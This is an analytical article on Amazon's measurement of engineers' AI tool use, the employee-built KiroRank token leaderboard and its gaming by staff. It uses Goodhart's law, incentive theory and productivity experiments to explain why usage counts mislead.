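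The term is still useful as an ideal. Vogels told ITPro that each new tool takes the profession further from the "code monkey" who only types, and ITPro likewise described developers as moving from an operational role to a more strategic one. Other journalists were warier. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Vogels has a vested interest in technologies his company makes, and Liguori's part of the keynote was largely about a product that Amazon sells. Capital Brief, one of six outlets at a conference interview with Vogels, said he seemed determined not to give concise answers.

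His advice is hardest to apply to training junior engineers. In the keynote he urged senior engineers to review code with juniors because people learn the craft from one another. In London he said that senior developers don't want to go over code with a junior, and that AI can help juniors learn a large program while seniors do the work they are best at. Based on these statements, a manager could either praise a senior engineer for reviewing code with a new graduate every week or ask why she hadn't left it to the AI.

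## How did Amazon count AI use before the memo?

Amazon had a way to measure software delivery well before its employees competed over tokens. In December 2023, senior leaders asked Jim Haughwout, the vice president in charge of its engineers' tools, how better tools produced business value. Bethany Otto led the small team that worked on the answer. She recalled the question as "This is great, but what does Amazon get for this?" in a talk at *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

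They borrowed a calculation from Amazon's retail business, which divides the full cost of getting goods to customers by the number of items. The software version, which Haughwout explains in AWS's *Quantifying the Impact of Developer Experience*, divides the total cost of delivering software by the number of units delivered. For many teams, a unit is a deployment, the release of new or changed software to customers. If a team costs $40,000 a week and deploys 20 times that week, each deployment costs $2,000. Teams that make mobile apps, which have fixed release cycles, count completed code changes instead.

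Haughwout reported that this cost fell by 15.9% in 2024. The formula doesn't count AI use, so a coding assistant improves the figure only if a team delivers more or spends less. He warned that measures tied too closely to particular activities risk "being gamed". Less than a year after his article came out, Amazon had to deal with a leaderboard that ranked people by one such activity, using AI.

### From encouragement to tracking

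In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, urged staff in a message to use and experiment with AI. He wrote that the company was still near the beginning and wanted to move faster. Kiro came out the following month.

By November, Amazon was also steering engineers towards Kiro. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) quotes an internal memo in which the company promised to keep supporting the tools already in use but did not plan to add more from other companies. Two senior vice presidents signed it, according to *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*. One was Dave Treadwell, who asked staff six months later not to use AI for its own sake.

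Some engineers wanted a different tool. About 1,500 employees backed the formal adoption of Claude Code in one internal forum thread, according to a February 2026 Business Insider report repeated in Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*. Amazon replied that roughly 70% of its software engineers used Kiro, but that figure doesn't measure how many would have chosen it freely.

The same month, The Information reported on how Amazon tracked this use. In *How Amazon Tracks Employee AI Usage*, Perloff cites two people with knowledge of Clarity, an internal system that records how often employees use AI tools and whether they come to the office. Clarity shows AI use by team, and at least some managers can see which tools people are using. A spokesperson defended the practice, saying "Understanding how employees adopt new technology helps us support them", according to *Amazon Tracking Employee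 Usage of AI*.

How managers used the data is less clear. Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*, which relays The Information's report, says Amazon considered AI use in staff evaluations. Amazon said in May that it did not encourage token use as a measure of a developer's performance. Both could be true, because a manager can ask an engineer about AI in a review without checking a token count.

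AWS gave its customers more sceptical advice about such numbers. In an article for executives, it called the percentage of code that AI generates a "common vanity metric" and recommended a controlled comparison instead.

### The retail division's document

In April 2026, Business Insider obtained an internal document from Stores, Amazon's retail business, that describes the counting in much more detail. It covers more than 2,100 engineering teams. About 60% of them had adopted "AI-native" practices by February, and Stores wanted 80%, according to People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*.

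"AI-native" means using AI throughout software development, from the first plan to maintenance after release. The published accounts don't give a test for when a team qualifies, so it is unclear whether the 60% includes a team whose members all use AI to draft designs but release software entirely by hand.

The division also expected most teams to triple the speed at which they released software, and at least 25 teams to raise their output tenfold during the year. The S-Team, Jassy's group of senior executives, followed progress toward these goals.

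Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) lists four of the measures.

| Measure | What it records | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | Engineers who use an AI tool during the month | Input |
| Value Deriving Events | How often engineers generate output with AI or give feedback on it | Input |
| Weekly deployments per engineer | Releases, adjusted for the number of engineers | Throughput |
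| Net promoter score | How willing engineers are to recommend a tool | Opinion |

Judging by the published description, a "Value Deriving Event" need not produce any value. Suppose an engineer asks an AI tool to summarise a fault report, finds the summary wrong and marks it as unhelpful. Both the summary and the feedback seem to fit the definition, although the engineer got nothing from either. The measure is more informative than a list of people who have access, because it requires someone to do something with a tool, but it still mostly counts use.

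The document acknowledged that this was risky. It cited Goodhart's law, which says that a metric tends to distort behaviour once it becomes a target, and told managers to balance measurement with meaningful outcomes. It also said, "Set clear adoption and engagement targets." Tracking several measures gives some protection, since a team that used its tools heavily but had a poor opinion of them would stand out. An anxious team would still have a reason to raise its numbers.

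The document also includes engineers' complaints, so the evidence of discontent doesn't come only from people who spoke to reporters. Engineers objected to centrally driven mandates, unclear measures of success and having to report their own progress. They found some tools hard to set up, and so many tools overlapped that people called it "AI sprawl".

Amazon planned to respond with more collaboration, more freedom for teams to choose their tools and a central place for them to learn from one another. It also planned to replace manual reports with automatic tracking. This would save engineers a tedious job, but it wouldn't capture explanations they could give in a report, such as that the tool was useless that week, unless someone asked for them.

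### Six tenets for using AI

The division also had six rules for working with AI, which Business Insider's *Read Amazon's 6 internal tenets for AI adoption* (2026) gives in full. Three of them call for restraint. "AI-native is not AI-exclusive" means choosing the best approach to a problem, even when that isn't AI. "Cutting edge, not bleeding edge" means sometimes passing over the newest improvements. "No black boxes" means giving up some performance or savings so that people can understand and trace what the division's systems do.

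Another tenet, "With you, not for you", requires teams that join a pilot to contribute their own time and expertise, and another, "Not all preferences are requirements", puts the needs of hundreds of teams ahead of the wishes of a few. The "we" in the tenets therefore seems to mean a group that supplies AI to other teams, not every engineer in the division.

"Delivery first, cost second" fits least well with what happened next. It means building something that works and reducing the computing bill later. That is a sensible order for a useful product, and it doesn't excuse running agents on useless tasks. But anyone who followed it in April had little reason to worry about tokens, and by the end of May Amazon was quite worried about them.

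### A weekly target and a ranking

On 12 May, the Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and had begun tracking token consumption earlier in the year. PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use* notes that the newspaper called the tracking displays leaderboards, while Amazon called them dashboards.

The weekly target applied to individual developers, who could meet it by using AI for a coding task once a week. A developer who asked Kiro one question every Monday would count the same as a colleague who ran agents all day. The retail division's 80% goal was separate and required teams to change how they worked.

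The weekly target alone therefore gave people little reason to use large numbers of tokens. A ranking gave them more reason, because however many they used, a colleague might use more. KiroRank also came with awards that appeared beside employees' names in PhoneTool, Amazon's internal directory. *When the Agent Games Your Metric* (Seven, 2026) compares these awards to achievements in a video game. Doug Seven, who used to run the Amazon coding assistants CodeWhisperer and Q Developer, remembers that adoption figures were easy to produce and to explain to executives, but that it was much harder to prove that a tool had changed how people built software.

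Climbing the ranking took little skill. Agents use tokens whenever they work, whether or not anyone needs the result, so employees ran them in loops on needless tasks through Kiro and MeshClaw. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, MeshClaw agents can sort email and trigger deployments. For example, someone who reads their inbox twice a day could have an agent sort it every ten minutes, or 144 times a day.

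### What employees said about the pressure

Almost all accounts of employees' motives come from unnamed staff. "There is just so much pressure to use these tools," one told the Financial Times. Amazon had told staff that token statistics would not count in performance reviews, but several people believed managers watched the statistics anyway. Another employee said tracking "creates perverse incentives" and that some colleagues were very competitive about it.

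404 Media spoke to employees who admitted cheating to climb the ranking. One did so after management complained that they weren't using AI enough. The complaint came in a performance review, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Seven concludes that this employee was complying with the company rather than rebelling against it. If the account is accurate, at least one manager raised AI use in a review, whatever the official policy on token statistics.

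One employee who automated prompts to raise their score described getting the most out of the system as "the most fun I've had at work". Some employees may have padded their scores more as a game than out of fear, but the published accounts don't show which motive was more common.

Workers outside engineering complained as well. The Guardian's *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* draws on accounts from more than half a dozen current and former corporate employees, including researchers and data analysts. They said Amazon was introducing AI haphazardly, tracking how much they used it and making them less productive. They also worried that they were training their own replacements. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their careers.

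These accounts are good evidence that padding happened, particularly where people admitted to it, but they are a poor guide to its scale. Reporters tend to hear from people with a complaint, and a few dozen people could produce many tokens if their agents ran all night. Without a count of the padded tokens or the people responsible, padding could have been anything from a nuisance to a large part of Amazon's internal AI use.

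Amazon told PYMNTS that it had no central mandate for teams to use AI tools and that it tracked tokens to understand cost and efficiency. But in Amazon's own document, the retail division's engineers had complained of centrally driven mandates. A target is not strictly a mandate, though it may feel like one to an engineer whose manager has to report progress towards 80%.

### The end of KiroRank

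Amazon shut down KiroRank on 29 May, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Newsday's report is dated 4 June, and some later coverage places the closure in June.

That week, Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to Business Insider's *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026). He asked them to use it to innovate and to solve problems for customers and the business. According to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, he also said that the leaderboard had begun with "good intentions" but had cost Amazon money because employees inflated their token use.

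In its internal closing announcement, Amazon said the project had achieved its aim of making people aware of how AI could speed up development, now that the tools were in wide use. Employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons for closing it were cheating and waste.

These explanations are compatible, because once most people know about AI, a tool for raising awareness is of little use and further competition mainly raises costs. Treadwell's remarks are the best evidence that cost mattered, because he was a senior executive describing a problem at his own company. They also support the employees' accounts of padding, though they don't show how widespread it was.

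Amazon responded publicly that KiroRank had never been official. A spokesperson told Business Insider that it was an informal tracker made by a group of employees and "was never intended to promote the use of ...". Amazon told Fortune that it was a beta version and that only some employees used it. Employees told reporters that it was open to people across the company. Both accounts may be right, since people across the company could have had access to it without all of them using it.

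No account disputes that employees built KiroRank, so it is unfair to describe the ranking as an order from Amazon's leadership. It still mattered, because its awards appeared in the company's directory and it rewarded behaviour that at least one manager was asking for. According to one worker, many comments under the closing announcement asked Amazon to bring it back. Meta also had an employee-made leaderboard, which came down after press coverage in April.

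After closing the KiroRank leaderboard, Amazon still tracked tokens to understand costs and let teams decide how to track their own use. An engineer could therefore still appear in a manager's figures over the summer. When KiroRank closed, Amazon also still had its target of more than 80% of developers using AI each week, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

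### Normalised deployments

Amazon reportedly turned to a measure called normalised deployments to evaluate the use of its AI tools. According to heise online, following the Financial Times, it records how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. The Decoder says it tracks AI-generated code that is actually useful, while Seven says it measures whether such code reaches users. A developer could do well by one of these descriptions and badly by another.

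Amazon's researchers had already used the name in Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices*. They count "normalized deployments per builder week", where a builder is someone who makes software. A team of eight that deploys 24 times in a week averages three deployments per builder. Dividing by builders and weeks already accounts for team size and time, so "normalized" probably refers to some further adjustment. The researchers don't explain it, but it might correct for some kinds of software needing many more deployments than others.

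They used the measure to study Q Developer, the assistant that Seven once ran, with this equation:

*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + *βy*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + *γX*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

*y*ᵢₜ is the number of normalised deployments per builder for team *i* in week *t*. *a*ᵢ covers lasting differences between teams, such as the kind of software they maintain, and *λ*ₜ covers anything that affects every team in the same week, such as a public holiday. The *β* term accounts for the tendency of busy weeks to follow busy weeks. *X*ᵢₜ contains the share of the team using Q Developer and how often the team had to reverse a release or step in by hand, and *γ* is the effect of each. *ε*ᵢₜ is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

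In this equation, AI use is a possible cause of deployments. KiroRank rewarded people for using AI, whether or not it led to any deployments.

The older measure also counts a deployment whether or not AI wrote any of the code, while the one described in May seems to be specifically about AI-assisted code. The May measure may be the older one, a revision of it, or a separate measure with a similar name. Seven describes normalised deployments as a "first guess". If the May measure is the older one, Amazon had been using it for some time before KiroRank closed.

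Either version should be harder to inflate than a token count, because an agent that sorts an inbox all night uses many tokens without deploying anything.

### What deployments can reward by mistake

Amazon's own research found that teams whose on-call engineers received more alarms had a lower cost per deployment, because an alarm can lead to an urgent fix, which counts as another deployment. For example, a team that spends $40,000 a week on 20 deployments spends $2,000 on each. If its software breaks five times and each repair needs a release, the same budget covers 25 deployments at $1,600 each, and the team looks 20% more efficient because of the failures. The researchers acknowledge that this reactive work may not be the most useful to customers in the long term.

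A team could also release one change in five parts. Engineers often have good reason to do this, because small releases are easier to check and reverse, so a manager couldn't tell from the count whether the team was being careful or padding its figures. MeshClaw agents can also trigger deployments, so some of the automation that inflated KiroRank could inflate a raw deployment count too. The adjustment implied by "normalised" may correct for this, but nobody outside Amazon can check.

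Seven suggests checking whether released software stays in use. He would also weight failures by severity and measure how much new code engineers rewrite or delete within 30 days. Even then, a count of releases would miss much of what senior engineers are expected to do under the role guidelines. A design that saves another team a month of work, or a decision not to build something, may produce no deployment.

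Amazon has tried to guard against some of these errors. Otto explained that it pairs its cost figure with "tension metrics", which are meant to show whether speed is harming quality. Her team needed three attempts to define one of these metrics. It first counted serious fault reports, then divided them by normalised deployments so that teams didn't look worse just for releasing more. When the team found that bots were distorting the number of reports, it counted only those that a person had acted on.

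This check also has a weakness, because it divides the number of serious faults by the number of deployments. A team with ten serious faults and 20 deployments has a rate of 0.5. If it splits the same work into 40 deployments, the rate falls to 0.25, although customers suffer just as many faults. Unless the normalising corrects for this, splitting work would improve the measures of both speed and quality.

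Otto also responded to Goodhart's law, saying that Amazon compares each team with its own past rather than with other teams. This removes the competition that made KiroRank so easy to exploit, and it is fairer to teams with difficult software. But a team can still beat last year's figure by splitting its work into smaller, more frequent releases.

Amazon has not said whether it uses these safeguards with the measure that reportedly followed KiroRank, how it decides whether code is meaningful, or how much of the code AI must write. It also matters whether managers see normalised deployments for each team or for each engineer. Otto's colleagues found, in five years of data on tens of thousands of developers, that engineers who completed reviews unusually fast tended to drift back to their team's average. The Amazon researchers likewise treat the pace of code reviews as a team result, partly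 so that no one uses it to judge individual engineers. Listing normalised deployments by engineer would remove that protection.

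## Why does a usage count mislead once people are judged by it?

Goodhart's law, which Amazon's retail division cited in its April document on AI adoption, comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s, central banks saw that the money supply moved with things they cared about, such as inflation, and some set targets for the money supply. The relationships then broke down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975 that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a later account, which a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he recalls that he meant the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" and that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities the banks had chosen as targets.

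The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* in 1997. Those audits looked more at what the universities provided for students' education than at the education itself. A company that counts its engineers' use of AI tools is similarly measuring what goes into their work rather than the work itself.

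The American psychologist Donald Campbell had the same worry about government programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, over a year before Goodhart's remark. Under Campbell's law, the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the number will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018).

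Goodhart's law predicts that token counts will become a poor measure of useful work. Campbell's version is more worrying for Amazon because it predicts that the work itself may also suffer, for example if engineers choose tasks for how long an agent can spend on them.

Both laws concern what happens when people are under pressure to meet a measure, which is why the memo that Terkowitz introduced can warn against token targets and still recommend looking at token counts. But managers don't fully control whether a count becomes a target. For Amazon employees who believed their managers were watching the count, it already was one, whatever the official policy.

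### Five teams and a token count

Suppose five teams, A to E, use 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units of tokens in a month and deliver 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 features. A manager then announces that teams will be judged by their token use. Teams A and B start running agents for no particular purpose, and their use rises to 60 and 55 units. Every team delivers as many features as before.

The correlation between tokens and features measures how closely they rise together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is calculated from each team's distance from the average number of tokens, multiplied by its distance from the average number of features. The average number of features is 5, and the average number of tokens is 30 before the announcement and 47 after it.

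| Team | Features | Tokens before | Product before | Tokens after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | −20 × −3 = 60 | 60 | 13 × −3 = −39 |
| B | 3 | 20 | −10 × −2 = 20 | 55 | 8 × −2 = −16 |
| C | 5 | 30 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 30 | −17 × 0 = 0 |
| D | 6 | 40 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 40 | −7 × 1 = −7 |
| E | 9 | 50 | 20 × 4 = 80 | 50 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Total | 25 | 150 | 170 | 235 | −50 |

The calculation then divides the total of the products by a number that reflects how widely the teams vary. The squared distances add up to 30 for features, 1,000 for tokens before the announcement, and 580 for tokens after it.

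Before: 170 ÷ √(1,000 × 30) = 170 ÷ 173.2 = 0.98

After: −50 ÷ √(580 × 30) = −50 ÷ 131.9 = −0.38

Before the announcement, the manager could have estimated quite well how much a team delivered from the number of tokens it used. Afterwards, the same estimate would be misleading, and the company pays for 57% more tokens but gets no additional features.

Tilo reports that the memo advises looking at the teams near the 10th and 90th percentiles, but this would probably catch only part of the problem. With five teams, those are the lowest and the highest. The manager would visit team A, find 60 units of tokens and only two features, and probably discover the idle agents. The manager would miss team B, because it is second from the top. Team C would now be at the bottom and have to explain its low use, although it has changed nothing and delivers more than A or B. The manager would also lose a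 chance to find out why A and B originally used so little AI, which might have been the most useful thing to know.

More cautious padding would be harder to spot. If A and B each stopped at 35 units, E would still be the highest and C would be the lowest, so neither of the teams with idle agents would get a visit. The correlation would still look healthy at 0.78, but the company would be paying for 27% more tokens. Cautious padding may also be the more common temptation, since someone like the nervous engineer at Microsoft only wants to avoid standing out.

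Comparing each team's tokens with its features every month would expose both kinds of padding. But it would take more work, and someone would have to decide what counts as a feature.

### Four ways the link can break

Idle agents are only one reason a usage count can stop tracking useful work. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four reasons, two of which do not require anyone to change their behaviour.

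"Regressional" Goodhart is the mildest form. Any imperfect measure mixes the goal with noise, so whoever chooses the highest scorers also chooses the luckiest. Team E may have used many tokens partly because its program is large and its agents have to reread more of it. If half of the variation in tokens among many teams came from useful work and half from such accidents, a team 20 units above average would typically have only 10 of those units from useful work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone and describes it as the easiest form to correct. A manager who knows roughly how noisy the count is can discount high scores accordingly.

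"Extremal" Goodhart happens when a measure moves far outside the range in which people observed it. The five teams used between 10 and 50 units, so good results at 50 are no reason to set a target of 500. An engineer may be able to check the results of five agent runs a day but not of fifty. A very high count may also reflect the rereading in a few long runs more than a lot of work. According to *Embedded Agency*, this kind of failure is hard to anticipate because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

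With "causal" Goodhart, the person in charge breaks the link between the measure and the goal by acting on the measure directly. Suppose team E has thorough automated tests, which let its agents work longer without help, using more tokens, and also let the team release features sooner. If a director tells team A to use 50 units too, A can comply in good faith by switching to a setting that makes its agents reason at greater length. Its token use rises, but it still has no tests. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the grades, which doesn't improve anyone's learning. The director would do better to help A write tests, without setting a target for its token use.

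The idle agents are a case of "adversarial" Goodhart, in which other people respond to the measure for their own reasons. The best-known example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Employees who ran agents in loops to climb KiroRank were doing much the same. Hardly anyone had a reason to run an agent without real work for it to do until the ranking created one, so before then a manager could safely ignore the possibility. A strong correlation from before a reward is introduced is therefore poor evidence of what will happen afterward.

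These four problems often occur together. All of them can arise when a manager sees that the best teams use the most tokens, sets a quota well above what any of those teams uses, and pays a bonus for reaching it.

### When the best reward is a weak one

A count can also do harm when everyone works honestly, because people have limited time and a reward for one task draws them away from others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing to teach the basic skills on the test, and that a fixed salary would be better.

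The economists' model supports the opponents under certain conditions. In its simplest form, a worker divides effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only one of them. The worker's pay is

*w* = *αx* + *β*

where *x* is measured performance, *α* is the reward for each unit of it and *β* is a fixed salary. The model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't much mind how they divide it. If *α* is zero, the employer can simply ask for a sensible mix. If *α* is above zero, an hour on the measured task earns extra and an hour on the other earns nothing, so the worker drops the other task. When the work is worthless without that other task, the best value of *α* is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this holds even for workers who don't mind taking risks with their pay.

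For example, suppose an engineer is happy to work 40 hours a week, divided between visible features and less visible care, such as design, testing and helping colleagues. The value of her week is the square root of the hours on features multiplied by the hours on care. If she spends 20 hours on each, the value is √(20 × 20) = 20. When she is offered a bonus for features, she works 45 hours, with 40 on features and 5 on care. The value falls to √(40 × 5), or about 14, which is almost 30% less, even though she works longer and spends twice as many hours on features. In the strict model she would give up care altogether and the value would fall to zero, but professional pride probably prevents that in most offices.

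Zero is not always the answer. In a more general version, the worker still does some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, and the best reward, in simplified notation, is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *dB*₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*²*k*)

*B*₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one. *d* is how much unmeasured work each extra measured hour displaces. The denominator reduces the reward when the measure is noisy (*σ*²), when the worker dislikes risk (*r*) and when extra effort quickly becomes tiring (*k*).

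Without noise, the denominator equals 1. If an hour of feature work is worth $100, an hour of care is worth $160, and each extra hour on features displaces half an hour of care, the best reward is 100 − 0.5 × 160 = $20, only a fifth of what the hour is worth by itself. If each extra hour displaces 0.7 of an hour of care, the best reward is −$12, and the company should discourage extra feature work even though that work is valuable.

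How strongly a company should reward AI use depends partly on the sign of *d*. If learning to use a coding agent leaves an engineer with more energy for design, *d* is negative and the company should reward AI use more strongly than it otherwise would. If looking after a dozen agents leaves no time for design, *d* is positive and the reward should be weaker. The model can't be used to determine which case is more common.

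The equation also covers padding. Starting an idle agent takes a minute, so it displaces very little other work, but the tokens it adds are worth nothing to the employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for effort that improves the figures without improving the work, and their example is the manipulation of accounts. A stronger reward encourages more of this effort, which is another reason to keep the reward weak. Engineers may respond just as readily to a promotion or a badge in the staff directory as to pay.

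### Lines of code, deployments and percentiles

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a freelance writer may be paid by the word, while a staff reporter at the same publication has a fixed salary. Few publishers would want their reporters to make every article as long as possible. Lines of code have the same problem, and the memo uses them as its example of a measure that conflicts with Invent and Simplify.

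Suppose a shopping site calculates delivery charges in six places, with 150 lines of nearly identical code in each. An engineer replaces the 900 lines with one shared version of 200. Measured by lines of code, her contribution is minus 700, even though the next person to change the charges will have to edit one piece of code instead of six and can't forget one of them.

Writing code by hand took time, so a high line count showed that somebody had been busy. That connection is weaker now that coding agents can produce thousands of lines while the engineer is away. Galetti (2026), in *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*, describes using AI to write 100,000 lines, a figure Amazon put in the article's headline two months before the memo criticised such counts. Beth Galetti runs human resources at Amazon and was arguing that its AI tools are for everyone, with or without a technical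 background. Nobody was assessing her as an engineer. The number is fine as evidence that she had really used the tools, but it doesn't show whether the software is any good or whether 10,000 lines would have been enough.

Deployments are closer to what a customer might notice, but counting them can still mislead because releasing more often may not make software more reliable. Teams that release often tend to have good automated tests, which also keep their software reliable. A team ordered to release more can do so without writing any tests, and may have less time to write them.

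That risk is real in Amazon's retail division, which aims to triple its release speed. According to People Matters, the division's document also told managers to treat AI like any other investment in automation and to measure its outcomes. That is good advice, but managers will find it hard to put outcomes ahead of a figure that the chief executive's team is watching.

Percentiles add competition, since a team can leave the bottom tenth only by overtaking another, which then has the same reason to use more.

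How badly a usage count misleads depends on what managers rank. Tom's Hardware's *big tech has a tokenmaxxing habit* separates whether people use AI at all from how heavily they use it, and considers the second the one that people can game. There is a mathematical reason to agree. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it harms the real goal. They prove that the difference depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. If such gaps are common enough, they favour the harmful form.

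One engineer can greatly inflate a token count by leaving an agent running all night, then starting ten more. A weekly record of who used AI limits this distortion because it counts each person at most once. Managers who follow the percentile advice would therefore be safer ranking teams by the share of engineers who use AI than by tokens, though they would learn less about how much anyone relies on it.

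### Why outcomes are hard to use too

The company wants lasting results, so judging people by those instead seems natural. The memo says they are hard to isolate, and a calculation suggests why.

Suppose a checkout page gets a million visits a week and 3% of them, or 30,000, end in an order. An engineer makes the page faster and raises orders by half a percent, or 150 a week. Chance alone would typically move the weekly total by about 170 in either direction, which could easily hide the improvement in one week's figures. After a year, the extra orders would come to 7,800, against typical chance variation of about 1,230, so the effect would be clear. But by then the company would probably have changed its prices, run several sales and redesigned half the page, all of which could also affect orders.

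Amazon could remove most of these distractions by showing the old page to some shoppers and the new one to others at the same time. That works well for a busy web page, but not for preventing outages or for much else that senior engineers do.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, tying pay to a noisy result costs the employer extra, because people who dislike risk need compensation for a variable income. That compensation grows with the square of the reward, so doubling a bonus quadruples the compensation needed. An engineer might also reasonably resent losing a bonus because a competitor cut its prices in December.

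Results are also hard to attribute to one person. Suppose three engineers build a feature worth $300,000 that would have failed without any one of them. Each can truthfully say that their work made a difference of $300,000, which adds up to three times what the feature is worth. Dividing the credit equally avoids the triple counting but weakens the incentive, since each engineer receives only a third of the benefit of working harder. Rewarding people for their individual projects instead may be worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that employees will then neglect teamwork, where it is hard to tell who did what, and they think this makes piece rates especially risky in large hierarchies, which include Amazon.

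One compromise is to work backwards from the result. In Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026), Caitlin Collins of Betterworks, which sells performance-management software, recommends choosing the business outcome first, then the behaviour that would show progress towards it, and then the daily activities behind that behaviour. For the checkout page, the outcome might be fewer abandoned orders, the behaviour testing each change on a few shoppers before full release, and the activity using an agent to prepare those tests. Managers would consider token use only at the last step, where it could help explain a lack of progress. Goodhart's law also applies to behaviours, so if a manager rewarded the number of tests, engineers would soon run many trivial ones to raise the count.

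### The case for rewarding use anyway

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed salary assumes that workers don't mind how they divide their time. Engineers who have worked one way for fifteen years often have a strong preference for it, so asking them to try something else may not be enough.

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg in May that Amazon's reported tokenmaxxing was unhealthy, but also that most people won't try something new without an incentive. "Humans are rigid in how they do things," he said. He had no doubt that AI tools could make people more productive, but he warned, "You get the behavior that you create the incentive for." A company that rewards people for using a resource should therefore expect them to use more of it, which it wants at first but may not want a year later.

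The argument is strongest when a new method is slower before it becomes faster. Suppose a kind of task takes an engineer four hours by hand. With a coding agent, her first ten attempts take five hours each, because she is learning what to ask for and what to check, and each later one takes three. She loses ten hours on the first ten tasks and recovers them over the next ten. An engineer with a deadline on Friday has a good reason never to start, although she would be better off within a few months.

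How much time she gains depends on how often she does the work. With two such tasks a week, she breaks even after ten weeks and saves about 84 hours over the rest of the year. With one a month, she is still eight hours behind at the end of the year, and some of what she learned may be out of date by then if the memo is right about how quickly good practice changes. Rewarding early use therefore makes sense for people who will use the skill regularly, but much less sense for engineers whose work gives an agent little to do.

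Rewarding AI use also makes sense only while people are learning. A reward for an engineer's first ten real tasks could get her past the slow part. By the hundredth task she needs no extra reason to continue, and rewarding her for more tokens would mostly lead to longer runs. A ranking does the opposite, because it mostly draws attention to people who already use AI heavily and always encourages them to use more. A modest threshold on real work, which expires after a few months, would provide the incentive during the period when Luria's argument applies.

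Employers may not need to reward the use of coding agents to encourage it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can encourage a task either by paying for it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. A manager who wants a team to learn coding agents could expect fewer features that month, and nobody would have a reason to leave an agent running overnight to raise their usage count.

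## Does heavier AI use go with more useful work?

According to the memo that Terkowitz introduced, token use and the adoption of AI tools "correlate well" with useful output. That could be true even if AI contributes little to the output, because other differences between teams may raise both AI use and output.

Good teams may simply adopt new tools sooner. In a hypothetical group of four teams, two have thorough automated tests, use 50 and 60 units of tokens a month, and ship ten features each. The other two have few tests, use 10 and 20 units, and ship five features each. Across all four teams, the correlation between tokens and features is 0.97, nearly perfect. But within each pair, the team that uses ten more units ships no more features.

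A team's AI use and number of releases also depend on the kind of work it does. A team that adds pages to a website has many small, familiar jobs that suit a coding agent, and it would release often even without one. A team that maintains a payment system makes fewer changes and spends longer checking each one. The website team will probably use more AI and release more often, even if both teams use AI as well as they can.

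Some counts of output also rise almost automatically when agents write code. The memo's throughput metrics include code changes and reviews. If agents produce most of a team's code changes, then its token count and its number of code changes both largely measure how much it uses AI.

Randomly assigning who uses AI can rule out differences between teams and kinds of work as explanations for an experiment's results, but those results are still unreliable if the experiment uses a poor measure of output.

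### Experiments with and without AI

In the best-known experiment, AI slowed programmers down. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, summarizes the experiment in an update on its research. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

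Coding agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest. But the developers misjudged their own speed, which is still a good reason to be careful with surveys.

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help, with tasks taking an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Neither result is conclusive, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

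The researchers consider these numbers unreliable, mostly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

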